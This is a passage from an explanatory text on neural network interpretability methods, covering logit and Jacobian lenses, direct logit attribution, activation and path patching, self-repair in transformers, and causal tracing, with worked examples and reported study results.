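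The two lenses can give very different results. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared them on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They gave the model prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and applied both lenses at the token for the city. The state was typically among the top five words from layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. The two lenses' directions for the same word had an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, rising to 0.79 at layer 33.

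Early layers still have access to the output's coordinates. Zahedi and colleagues also added a vector to the stream at the last token, pointing in a word's unembedding direction and as large as the stream itself. From layers 6 to 8 onwards, this made the model output the chosen word at least 90% of the time. The skips carry such a direction to the end almost unchanged. But the early layers mostly don't seem to store their intermediate results in those directions.

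The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens depends on the task. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both to look for words that the language model Minerva-7B represented internally but suppressed in its output. In layers between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens found such words for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21.

The Jacobian lens makes two approximations. It treats the later layers as a fixed linear map, although the slopes of nonlinear blocks vary with the input. It also multiplies the whole activation by slopes that are accurate only for small changes. In the earlier example where block 2 squares its input, a state of 1.1 leads to an output of 2.31, but multiplying the state by the slope there, 3.2, gives 3.52. Gurnee and colleagues also found the readouts noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The basic lens can only show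 concepts that correspond to a single token.

The readout can also miss a word that the stream contains. In tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the stream at that word's token with the stream for another word. The model then gave the new word's opposite in 80% of cases, so the stream must have contained the new word. Yet at layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked a word only about 200th at its own token. Words with many meanings ranked lower, perhaps because averaging over contexts removes whatever depends on the meaning in use.

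### Early classifiers in residual and dense networks

A dense network has no single stream to read, and because later layers have separate weights for each earlier output, training doesn't push two layers to use the same coordinates. A version of the logit lens would be possible in the last dense block, because the final classifier has weights for every layer's channels there, and one could apply those weights while leaving out the later layers' channels. The classifier has no such weights for the earlier blocks. One can attach a probe anywhere, but it may miss information unless it reads the whole bottleneck state.

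Researchers can also build classifiers into the middle of the network and train them with the rest of it. Unlike a probe, such a classifier changes the network it reads from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, wanted networks that could stop early on easy pictures. They added one middle classifier at a time to a ResNet and a DenseNet, at six depths, and gave it the same weight in training as the final classifier.

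On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the middle classifier lowered the ResNet's final accuracy by up to 7%, and the drop was larger when the classifier was attached earlier. The DenseNet's final accuracy fell much less and hardly depended on where the classifier was attached.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the middle classifier pushes early layers to produce features that are useful immediately, and that these layers lose information needed later. In a dense network, later layers can bypass those features and read the older outputs directly. This explanation is consistent with how the two networks are connected. A residual network also carries old information forward, but in the same stream as the features for the middle classifier. However, the experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the ResNet had lost information, and the two networks differ in more than their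 skip connections.

Dense connections didn't make the early layers good at classification, though. In both networks, the middle classifier was much more accurate when placed later. The ResNet's accuracy jumped just after the layers that shrink the image grid, which suggests that early layers lack features describing the picture as a whole. Huang and colleagues' own design computes such coarse features from the first layer on, and its early classifiers were substantially more accurate.

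### A network designed to be readable

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, tried to make every layer of an image network readable as evidence for particular classes. They argue that ordinary skip connections are not enough, because a block's output can be large enough to overwhelm what the skip carries. Their dampened skip connection limits it:

$$h_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{l}\right) h_{l-1} + \tfrac{1}{l} \tanh(F_l(h_{l-1}))\right)$$

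The tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1. The network's final step has no learned weights. Each class has its own fixed group of channels, and the class's score is the average of those channels over the image.

If the network has $N$ layers and we define $s_l = (l/N)\, h_l$, the formula becomes

$$s_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(s_{l-1} + \tfrac{1}{N} \tanh(F_l(h_{l-1}))\right)$$

This is an ordinary residual sum in which no layer can change any number by more than $1/N$. Farvardin and Chapman prove that this limit also holds across the layers that shrink the image. Their network has 24 layers, so the rescaled channels can change only gradually.

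The comparison network had the same layers but used ordinary skips and an ordinary final classifier. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skips, ordinary classifier | 92.97 | 75.07 | 76.98 |
| Dampened skips, ordinary classifier | 93.80 | 75.32 | 77.50 |
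| Dampened skips, fixed class channels | 93.13 | 77.03 | 81.78 |
| Better of two ResNets, standard training | 94.89 | 78.10 | 83.44 |

The dampened skips did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly. Most of the gain on ImageNet-100 came from the fixed class channels. The first three networks used a deliberately simple training method, and the full design was 1 to 2 percentage points behind the best ResNet, which had standard training. Farvardin and Chapman don't report the full design's accuracy with standard training, so the gap may not be due to the design.

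The middle layers are less clearly readable. The network's construction fixes what a channel means in the last layer before the scores. At layer 12 of 24, a rescaled channel can be at most 12/24 = 0.5, and the remaining 12 layers can lower it by up to 0.5, so they can erase any evidence present there. The guarantee of gradual change also doesn't prevent a channel from standing for something different at layer 12 than in the last layer.

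The experiments support this. For a picture of a stork, the "stork" channels responded to the grassy background in early layers and matched the bird only from about layer 12. Farvardin and Chapman also blanked out more and more of each picture, using the channels to rank the pixels by importance. The paper describes the order inconsistently, but the results make sense only if the least important pixels were removed first. The network kept more of its accuracy when they ranked the pixels with layer 24 than with layer 18, though both did better than a random choice.

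### Present, computed or used?

If "cat" is the top word in a readout after layer 20, that is evidence that information about the answer is present there. It doesn't show that layer 20 computed the information or that the model uses it at that point. If the readout comes from a probe or tuned lens, that tool may have done part of the computation that turns the information into an answer.

In a residual network, information present after layer 20 may have come from any earlier block. Comparing the readouts before and after the layer doesn't settle where it came from. Suppose the "cat" and "dog" logits are 2 and 3 before layer 20, and the layer subtracts 2 from the "dog" logit. "Cat" becomes the top answer, although the layer added nothing to its logit. In a transformer, a layer may also have copied the information from another token.

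Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. In the Dallas example, "Texas" was readable both at the token "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last token. Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to replace the "Texas" direction with another state's. At the city token in layer 21, this produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of prompts. At the last token, it did so at most 8% of the time, and in the Dallas example the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". Although the two readouts looked alike, the model computed the capital from the state at the city token.

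A model can also carry information that has little to do with its current task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions like "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything the researchers tested for, including the number and colours of objects that the question didn't mention. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that residual connections tend to inhibit the compression of information. Many probes on such a stream will therefore succeed at reading information that plays no part in the model's answer.

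The same caution applies to step-by-step reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma factual questions and told it to think step by step. For about 90% of the simple questions it answered correctly, a lens ranked the answer first at some position in the question, before the model had written any reasoning. They didn't edit the activations behind those readouts, so the model may have used the early answer or worked it out again while writing.

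## Can the output be divided into one share per layer?

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at some depth. Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to each block's output separately, which gives each block its own share of a logit. The shares add up to the logit because the final state of a residual network is a sum. But a share measures only what a block writes directly to the output, and a later block may write the opposite.

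### From a sum of blocks to a sum of shares

Let $v_0$ be the embedding, $v_i$ the output of block $i$, and $w_y$ the row of the unembedding for token $y$. Without normalisation, the logit of $y$ would be

$$w_y \cdot h_L = w_y \cdot v_0 + w_y \cdot v_1 + \dots + w_y \cdot v_L$$

Most transformers apply layer normalisation just before this step, with learned scales $\gamma$ and constants $\beta$. Only its division by the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$ prevents us from treating each term separately, because $\sigma$ depends on all of them together. The usual solution, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes it, is to record $\sigma$ while the model runs and treat it as a fixed number. Block $i$'s share is then

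$$s_i(y) = w_y \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot (v_i - \bar{v}_i)}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the mean of the numbers in $v_i$ and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Together with the constant $w_y \cdot \beta$, the shares add up to the model's actual logit. The same arithmetic can divide an attention sublayer's share among its heads and the tokens they attend to, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses to compare two parts of a prompt.

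A share of a single logit can mislead, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a block adds 2 to every logit, its share of the "cat" logit is 2, but it hasn't made "cat" any more likely. Researchers therefore often divide up the difference between two logits, which equals the difference between the two log probabilities. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), layers 10 and 11 had negative shares, so they reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

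The embedding also has a share, which belongs to no layer. According to Elhage and colleagues, this share can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The current token's embedding alone is sometimes enough to produce the model's answer. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model based on the design of GPT-2 small and zeroed every attention and feed-forward output at the token where the model makes its prediction. The model still gave its original answer in 12% of the cases tested.

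### What a fixed scale leaves out

Suppose the normalisation only divides the stream by its norm. Block A writes (3, 0) and block B writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), its norm is 5, and the normalised stream is (0.6, 0.8). If the "cat" logit is the first number in the normalised stream, A's share is 0.6 and B's is 0. Without B, the stream would be (3, 0), and dividing by its norm of 3 would give a "cat" logit of 1. B therefore lowers the logit by 0.4, although it writes nothing in the "cat" direction.

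Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared its share with its exact direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the average size of the direct effect. They also removed the division from GPT-2 models by replacing each $\sigma$ with a constant and training the models a little further. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, the difference was zero, as expected from the algebra.

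The 49% refers to the logit of the correct token. The error in logit differences could be smaller, because part of the effect of a change in scale can be the same for every logit. Oskin ran into this problem when removing components. Removal shrinks the stream, so the normalisation divides by less and inflates the logits. In GPT-2, removing components that supposedly supported an answer could even appear to raise its logit. Oskin therefore measured the answer's margin over its strongest competitor. This cancels any change common to all logits, though a change in scale still stretches or shrinks the margin.

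Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the normalisation scale. Confidence neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so their share of any logit difference is close to zero. They make the stream longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else and the model becomes less confident. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without the division.

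Fixing the scale is therefore safer when we ask whether "cat" beats "dog" than when we ask by how much. Leaving aside the constants $\beta$, the scale divides all logits by the same positive number, which changes the gaps between them but not their order. In a post-norm transformer, the approximation is also more demanding, because we have to fix a separate scale at every later block that an early contribution passes through.

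### Direct and total effects

Even without normalisation, a block's share can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. In a residual network whose three blocks multiply what they receive by 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, an input of 1 becomes 1.5, then 0.9, then 1.08. The blocks write 0.5, −0.6 and 0.18, which are their direct shares. To find a block's total effect, we set its output to zero, recompute the later blocks, and subtract the network's new output from its original output.

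| Source | Direct share | Effect through later blocks | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Block 1 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Block 2 | −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Block 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

Without block 2, the output is 1.8, so the block's total effect is 1.08 − 1.8 = −0.72. Block 2 adds −0.6 of this directly, and the other −0.12 comes from block 3, which multiplies that −0.6 by 0.2.

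The direct shares add up to the output of 1.08, of which the three blocks supply 0.08. The blocks' total effects add up to −0.18, which doesn't match any quantity in the network. The two sums differ because they count the paths from input to output differently. Removing a block closes every path through it, so the sum of the total effects counts a path through two blocks twice and the path through all three blocks three times. Direct logit attribution counts each path once, but assigns its whole contribution to the last block on the path. Block 3's share of 0.18, for example, includes 0.1 from the path through blocks 1 and 3.

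Other rules also produce shares that add up to the output. If we divided each path equally among its blocks, the blocks would get about 0.44, −0.55 and 0.20, which also add up to 0.08. So the fact that the shares add up to the output doesn't prove that they divide responsibility correctly.

The direct share measures what a block wrote towards an answer, given what it received. The total effect measures how the output would change without the block. The two can differ greatly, as they do in small transformers that learned modular addition. Only attention can move the two numbers being added to the token where the model answers, and one such model, studied by Nanda and colleagues, failed without it. Yet in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), the feed-forward sublayers supplied 88–99% of the correct logit, leaving attention a small direct share. These shares are exact because the models had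 no normalisation.

In larger language models, total effects can also be much smaller than the shares suggest. Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest shares, where a component is one feed-forward unit or one channel of an attention head. The answer's logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of those shares. Oskin attributes the difference to self-repair, in which the remaining components partly compensate for the removed ones.

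The same distinction applies to the effect of one component inside the network on another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that an ordinary derivative of one component with respect to another combines direct and indirect effects, and that in a residual network a direct effect can skip many layers.

### When one block erases another's output

Suppose an early block writes 5 in the "cat" direction for a middle block to use, and a later block then removes it by writing −5. The early block gets a share of 5 and the later one a share of −5, although together they leave the logit unchanged. Someone who saw only the first share would conclude that the early block strongly supports "cat".

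Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components perform such "memory management", because a transformer has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ was present in the stream $a$ with the projection ratio

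$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if all of $b$ is there and 0 if none is. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the eight heads in that third layer wrote against the early head's output, and together they typically removed about 91% of it.

The later heads were responding to the early head's output. When Janiak and colleagues removed that output from the information the later heads copy, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12.

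They then calculated shares of the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. For the erasing heads, they counted only the output that depended on the early head. The early head's shares and the erasing heads' shares had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

Finally, they wrote four prompts for which the early head seemed to favour the model's answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model scored "bottom" 1.07 higher than "top". Replacing the early head's input with 300 unrelated texts hardly changed its share in favour of "bottom", but the same replacement greatly changed the shares of four other heads that seemed important.

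Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head doesn't directly contribute to these four predictions, but the test shows only that the head's share is no evidence that it computed the answer from the cupboard, since it pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about. A constant push still affects the logit if later heads cancel only part of it. Janiak and colleagues recommend trying prompts with different correct answers, since a constant push then favours the right token in some and the wrong one in others. They also recommend measuring indirect effects by patching, and caution that they studied one head in one small model.

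### Cancellation between neighbouring layers

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker kind of cancellation across many models. It compared what each layer's attention and feed-forward sublayers together add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not, on average. The effect was absent before training and strongest in the first two-thirds of the network.

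Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer proposes features and the next layer rejects the inappropriate ones. If so, a negative share would often mark where the model rules out an answer. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) trace most of the effect to a less selective cause, which is that the usual gate functions don't close completely. The feed-forward neurons in these models take two readings of the stream, pass one through a gate function, and multiply the results. SiLU, for instance, turns −1 into about −0.27. A neuron that normally strengthens the direction it reads will therefore subtract a little of that direction when its gate is closed.

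Added up over thousands of neurons, this shrinks most of what the sublayer reads. In all ten gated models examined, the next feed-forward sublayer opposed the previous layer's output slightly less than it opposed that layer's output from a different token, so its opposition wasn't specific to what the previous layer had just written.

They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to 0.021, but only to −0.170 after the same training with the gate unchanged. The altered model predicted text somewhat worse, so the negative part seems useful to a model trained with it.

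This is strong evidence about the average effect. If layer 10 has a share of 2 for "cat" and layer 11 has a share of −0.5, we shouldn't assume that layer 11 detected evidence against a cat. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan didn't test individual features, so some components may still reject particular ones.

### Percentages of a small remainder

Cancellation also makes it hard to express shares as percentages. In the three-block example, the blocks together add 0.08, so block 1's share is 625% of their sum, block 2's is −750% and block 3's is 225%. If we instead ignore the signs and divide each contribution by the total of all three, we get 39%, 47% and 14%. Neither list is wrong, but the second gives the largest share of a positive sum to block 2, which lowered it.

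Oskin found that a prediction can seem to depend on a few components or on half the model, depending on whether the signs of the contributions are kept or ignored. Across 18 language models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In the model trained on GPT-2 small's design, the 53 components with the largest shares typically added up to 90% of the net. When signs were ignored, it took 23,971 of the model's 46,080 components to reach 90% of the total.

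Oskin argues that the smaller count is the right one, because most of the opposing contributions come from the model organising its residual stream. Removing the 128 components with the largest shares changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%. The top components matter, but the others may matter too, since their shares cancel only while all of them are in place. The components with the largest shares also usually aren't enough to produce the answer on their own. Oskin searched for small sets that could reproduce a prediction with every other component at that token zeroed, and typically found one with eight components. In the same cases, the eight components with the largest shares reproduced the prediction only 7% of the time.

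### Shares in plain and dense networks

In a plain network, the logits depend directly only on the last layer's output, so the last layer gets the whole direct share. With plain connections, the three example layers turn an input of 1 into −0.04, all of which is assigned to layer 3. But each layer's total effect is also −0.04, because zeroing any of them makes the output zero. The direct shares therefore show which layers connect directly to the output, but don't measure how much each layer affects it.

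A dense network with a linear readout has one term per layer, like a residual network, but each layer has its own output weights:

$$z_y = b_y + \sum_i u_{y,i} \cdot v_i$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit, $b_y$ is a constant, and $u_{y,i}$ are the readout's weights on layer $i$. Because the weights are separate, the network can give a layer zero weight in the readout while keeping it available to other layers. Suppose we give the example dense connections that reproduce the residual network, then set the output's weight on layer 1 to zero.

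| Wiring | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Residual | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Dense, output ignores layer 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Layer 1 now has no direct share, but layers 2 and 3 still take its output as input. Removing it would raise the output from 0.58 to 0.72, so its total effect is −0.14, which equals its indirect effect in the residual network. A dense network also doesn't need a later layer to erase an intermediate result, because the readout can give that result zero weight. Two layers can still have large shares with opposite signs if the readout uses both.

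In one respect, the division is cleaner for a DenseNet than for a transformer. After training, a DenseNet's batch normalisation uses stored statistics, so the scale doesn't depend on the image. The normalisation and the ReLU before the classifier also act on each channel separately, and each channel comes from a single layer, so we can add up the contributions of a layer's channels without approximation. In the original residual network for images, by contrast, the ReLU after each addition mixes the blocks' contributions. DenseNet's normalisation can, however, turn a channel of zeros into a positive constant, so a layer that outputs only zeros could still receive a share.

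But only layers that feed directly into the classifier get a share. In the 40-layer DenseNet from the weight map, those are the 12 layers of the last dense stretch and the transition layer before it. The direct contribution of the 24 layers in the first two stretches is part of the transition layer's share. We can't divide that share exactly among them, because the transition layer mixes their outputs before the final ReLU.

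## What does changing one layer show when later layers can compensate?

A block's direct share of a logit doesn't show whether the network needs the block. We can test this by changing the block's output and then running the rest of the network, but later blocks can respond to the changed stream and make up for most of the loss.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it has on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a version with two prompts and three runs. The first run stores the model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second records its normal answer to "The Colosseum is in", which is "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and token with the stored one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry some of the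 difference between the two landmarks.

The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares several prompts to pair with the Colosseum prompt. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and grammar. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes only the language, so patching from it may reveal nothing about how the model recalls the city. Patching can't detect components that do the same thing on both prompts, however much the answer depends on them.

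The result also depends on whether the patch copies a wrong value into a working run or a right value into a failing one. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the right answer alone. Copying a wrong value into one of them changes nothing, because the other still works. But if both start out wrong, copying the right value into either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, a wrong value in either one breaks the answer, and correcting only one doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two kinds of patch as separate tests, the first of whether an activation is necessary and the second of whether it is sufficient. When a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the patched head may still have held half of what the model needed, but *PatchLens* takes the unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere.

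### Path patching

Patching a block's output changes the input to every later block, while path patching changes only the input to one chosen component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, introduced the technique. The method patches a sending head, holds the other heads at their original values, and records what the receiving component would compute. A final run then patches only the receiver, using the recorded value. The method doesn't hold the feed-forward sublayers fixed, so a "direct" path between two heads can still run through them.

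Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For a residual network with two blocks,

$$y = x_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2 + f_1(x_3))$$

If the input is the same in all four places, we get the ordinary network. Changing only $x_3$ changes only the path through both blocks. This also works for nonlinear blocks, because it doesn't require splitting a block's output into separate parts.

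Take the earlier example in which block 1 computes $0.1h$, block 2 computes $h^2$, and an input of 1 gives 2.31. On an input of 2, block 1 would write 0.2 instead of 0.1. We can send that new value along either route or both:

| Where block 1's new output goes | Network output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.31 | 0 |
| Straight to the output | 2.41 | 0.10 |
| Into block 2 | 2.54 | 0.23 |
| Both | 2.64 | 0.33 |

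Ordinary patching gives only the last row. Path patching shows that most of the change comes through block 2.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, in a small model with two attention layers. The account holds that these heads read some tokens directly through the skip connection and get the rest of their input from one particular head in the first layer. Keeping only those paths explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads raised this to 49%, so the simple account had left out much of the first layer's influence.

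### Zero, average or another input's value

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to replace an activation with its value from a matched prompt. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and an average is only slightly better justified. Zeroing can do great damage even when an activation holds no information about the input, as with the skip connection that carried a constant. Resampling, which takes the value from another input, keeps activations closer to those the model normally produces. But the result depends on which input is chosen, so researchers need to average results over several inputs.

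Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three choices on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. Their midpoint $m$ is 3, and the difference $\Delta$ (the other statement's value minus the original) is −2. Replacing the original with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The original value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0, and the false statement's value −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, which is three times as far past the midpoint as the false statement's value. So zeroing the neuron on the true statement produces a signal for "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true". On the false statement, zeroing makes the signal for "false" three times as strong.

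An average taken over many prompts is near the midpoint overall, but not for every pair. If a pair's two values are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint is large relative to the gap between them. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron with different replacement values may therefore be running quite different experiments.

### How much do later layers compensate?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer, one at a time, with values from 15 other prompts. They expected each replacement to lower the answer's score by at least the sublayer's direct effect, because later layers would also lose an input. The drop was smaller than that on most prompts and in most layers.

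In one example from Chinchilla 7B, replacing attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward sublayers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that such backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for them.

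Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token and removing it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

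Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on the tokens where they had the largest direct effects. But the amount of self-repair differed greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. So we can't recover a head's original contribution by multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

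Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when the loss of a head shortens the stream. If the scale falls from $S$ to $S'$, and no other component responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51. With this 2% change in scale, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

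Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with each token's figure limited to between 0 and 100%. They call this a rough indication. Elsewhere they give 30% as the share of self-repair due to normalisation, which is a different quantity. The effect on the normalisation scale also depends on how the head's output is replaced. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zeroing its output shrank the scale every time, while resampling did so 91% of the time.

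Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 as a result, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

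### Backups or counterweights?

The best-studied case of this compensation involves the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three of these heads help the model produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the lead of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads, known as backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

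To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs. The lead dropped by a further 0.57. They also repeated the ablation with the normalisation scales fixed, and the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of the repair in this case isn't a side effect of rescaling.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact model can distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure how much a head's ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. But researchers must already know the main heads to use this method, and they would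 have to repeat it for each set of heads removed.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on at all. They studied four language models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons by degrees from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and measured the contribution $E$ of 81 later components, mostly single neurons and directions within sublayers. For 68 of them, it followed a line

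$$E = a + \gamma\lambda$$

with a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. If $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.9$, for instance, a component contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 1 when the dose is zero. It looks like a backup that wakes up after damage, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

The lines also predicted responses at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its response should have shown a step. But the study covered one task at one token, and it tested components chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. The response also levelled off beyond the range of natural values. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.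 This needn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping one natural value for another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

Patrawala and colleagues found a similar graded response between neighbouring layers. As they scaled one layer's output from zero to double its normal size, the next layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly. When they removed the output entirely, some layers wrote in its direction instead of against it. However, they found no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, which does have backup name movers, so the two kinds of compensation probably have at least partly different causes.

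### Does compensation need a residual stream?

Suppose block 10 uses two earlier results to compute that a picture shows a cat. If we remove block 10's output, the skip connection still carries both results to block 11, which may be able to do the same calculation. Block 11 would then add its answer to the same sum, and later blocks could use it as they would have used block 10's.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that some early heads read a signal that a task needs doing, perform the task, and write an output that keeps later heads from repeating it. If such a head were removed, the signal would remain and a later head would perform the task. As evidence, they report that backup name movers begin to move names when given the stream that the main name movers normally read. But induction heads and the heads that copy the previous token don't seem to undergo much self-repair, although they use the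 same stream. Skip connections make compensation possible, but whether a later block compensates depends on training.

In a plain network, each layer's output is a bottleneck state, so later layers can't make up for the loss of a whole layer. They can still compensate for the loss of part of a layer if other units in that layer carry the same information. In a dense network, a later layer could repeat the lost calculation using the earlier outputs it receives directly, if it had suitable weights and the layers after it used its result in place of the missing one.

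These claims are inferred from how the layers are connected. The self-repair experiments all used transformers, including those in *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studied models for tabular data. When a middle or late layer was skipped in those models, predictions read from successive layers got worse and then recovered, but in most of the models they didn't recover when an early layer was skipped. VGG's collapse after losing any layer is consistent with the argument about plain networks, but Veit and colleagues measured only its error, not how the remaining layers responded.

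### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal tracing uses patching to find where a model processes a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a second run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually kept the model from predicting "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

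Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 of 48 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Since the restored stream includes everything earlier layers added, Meng and colleagues also restored sublayer outputs separately. At that token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

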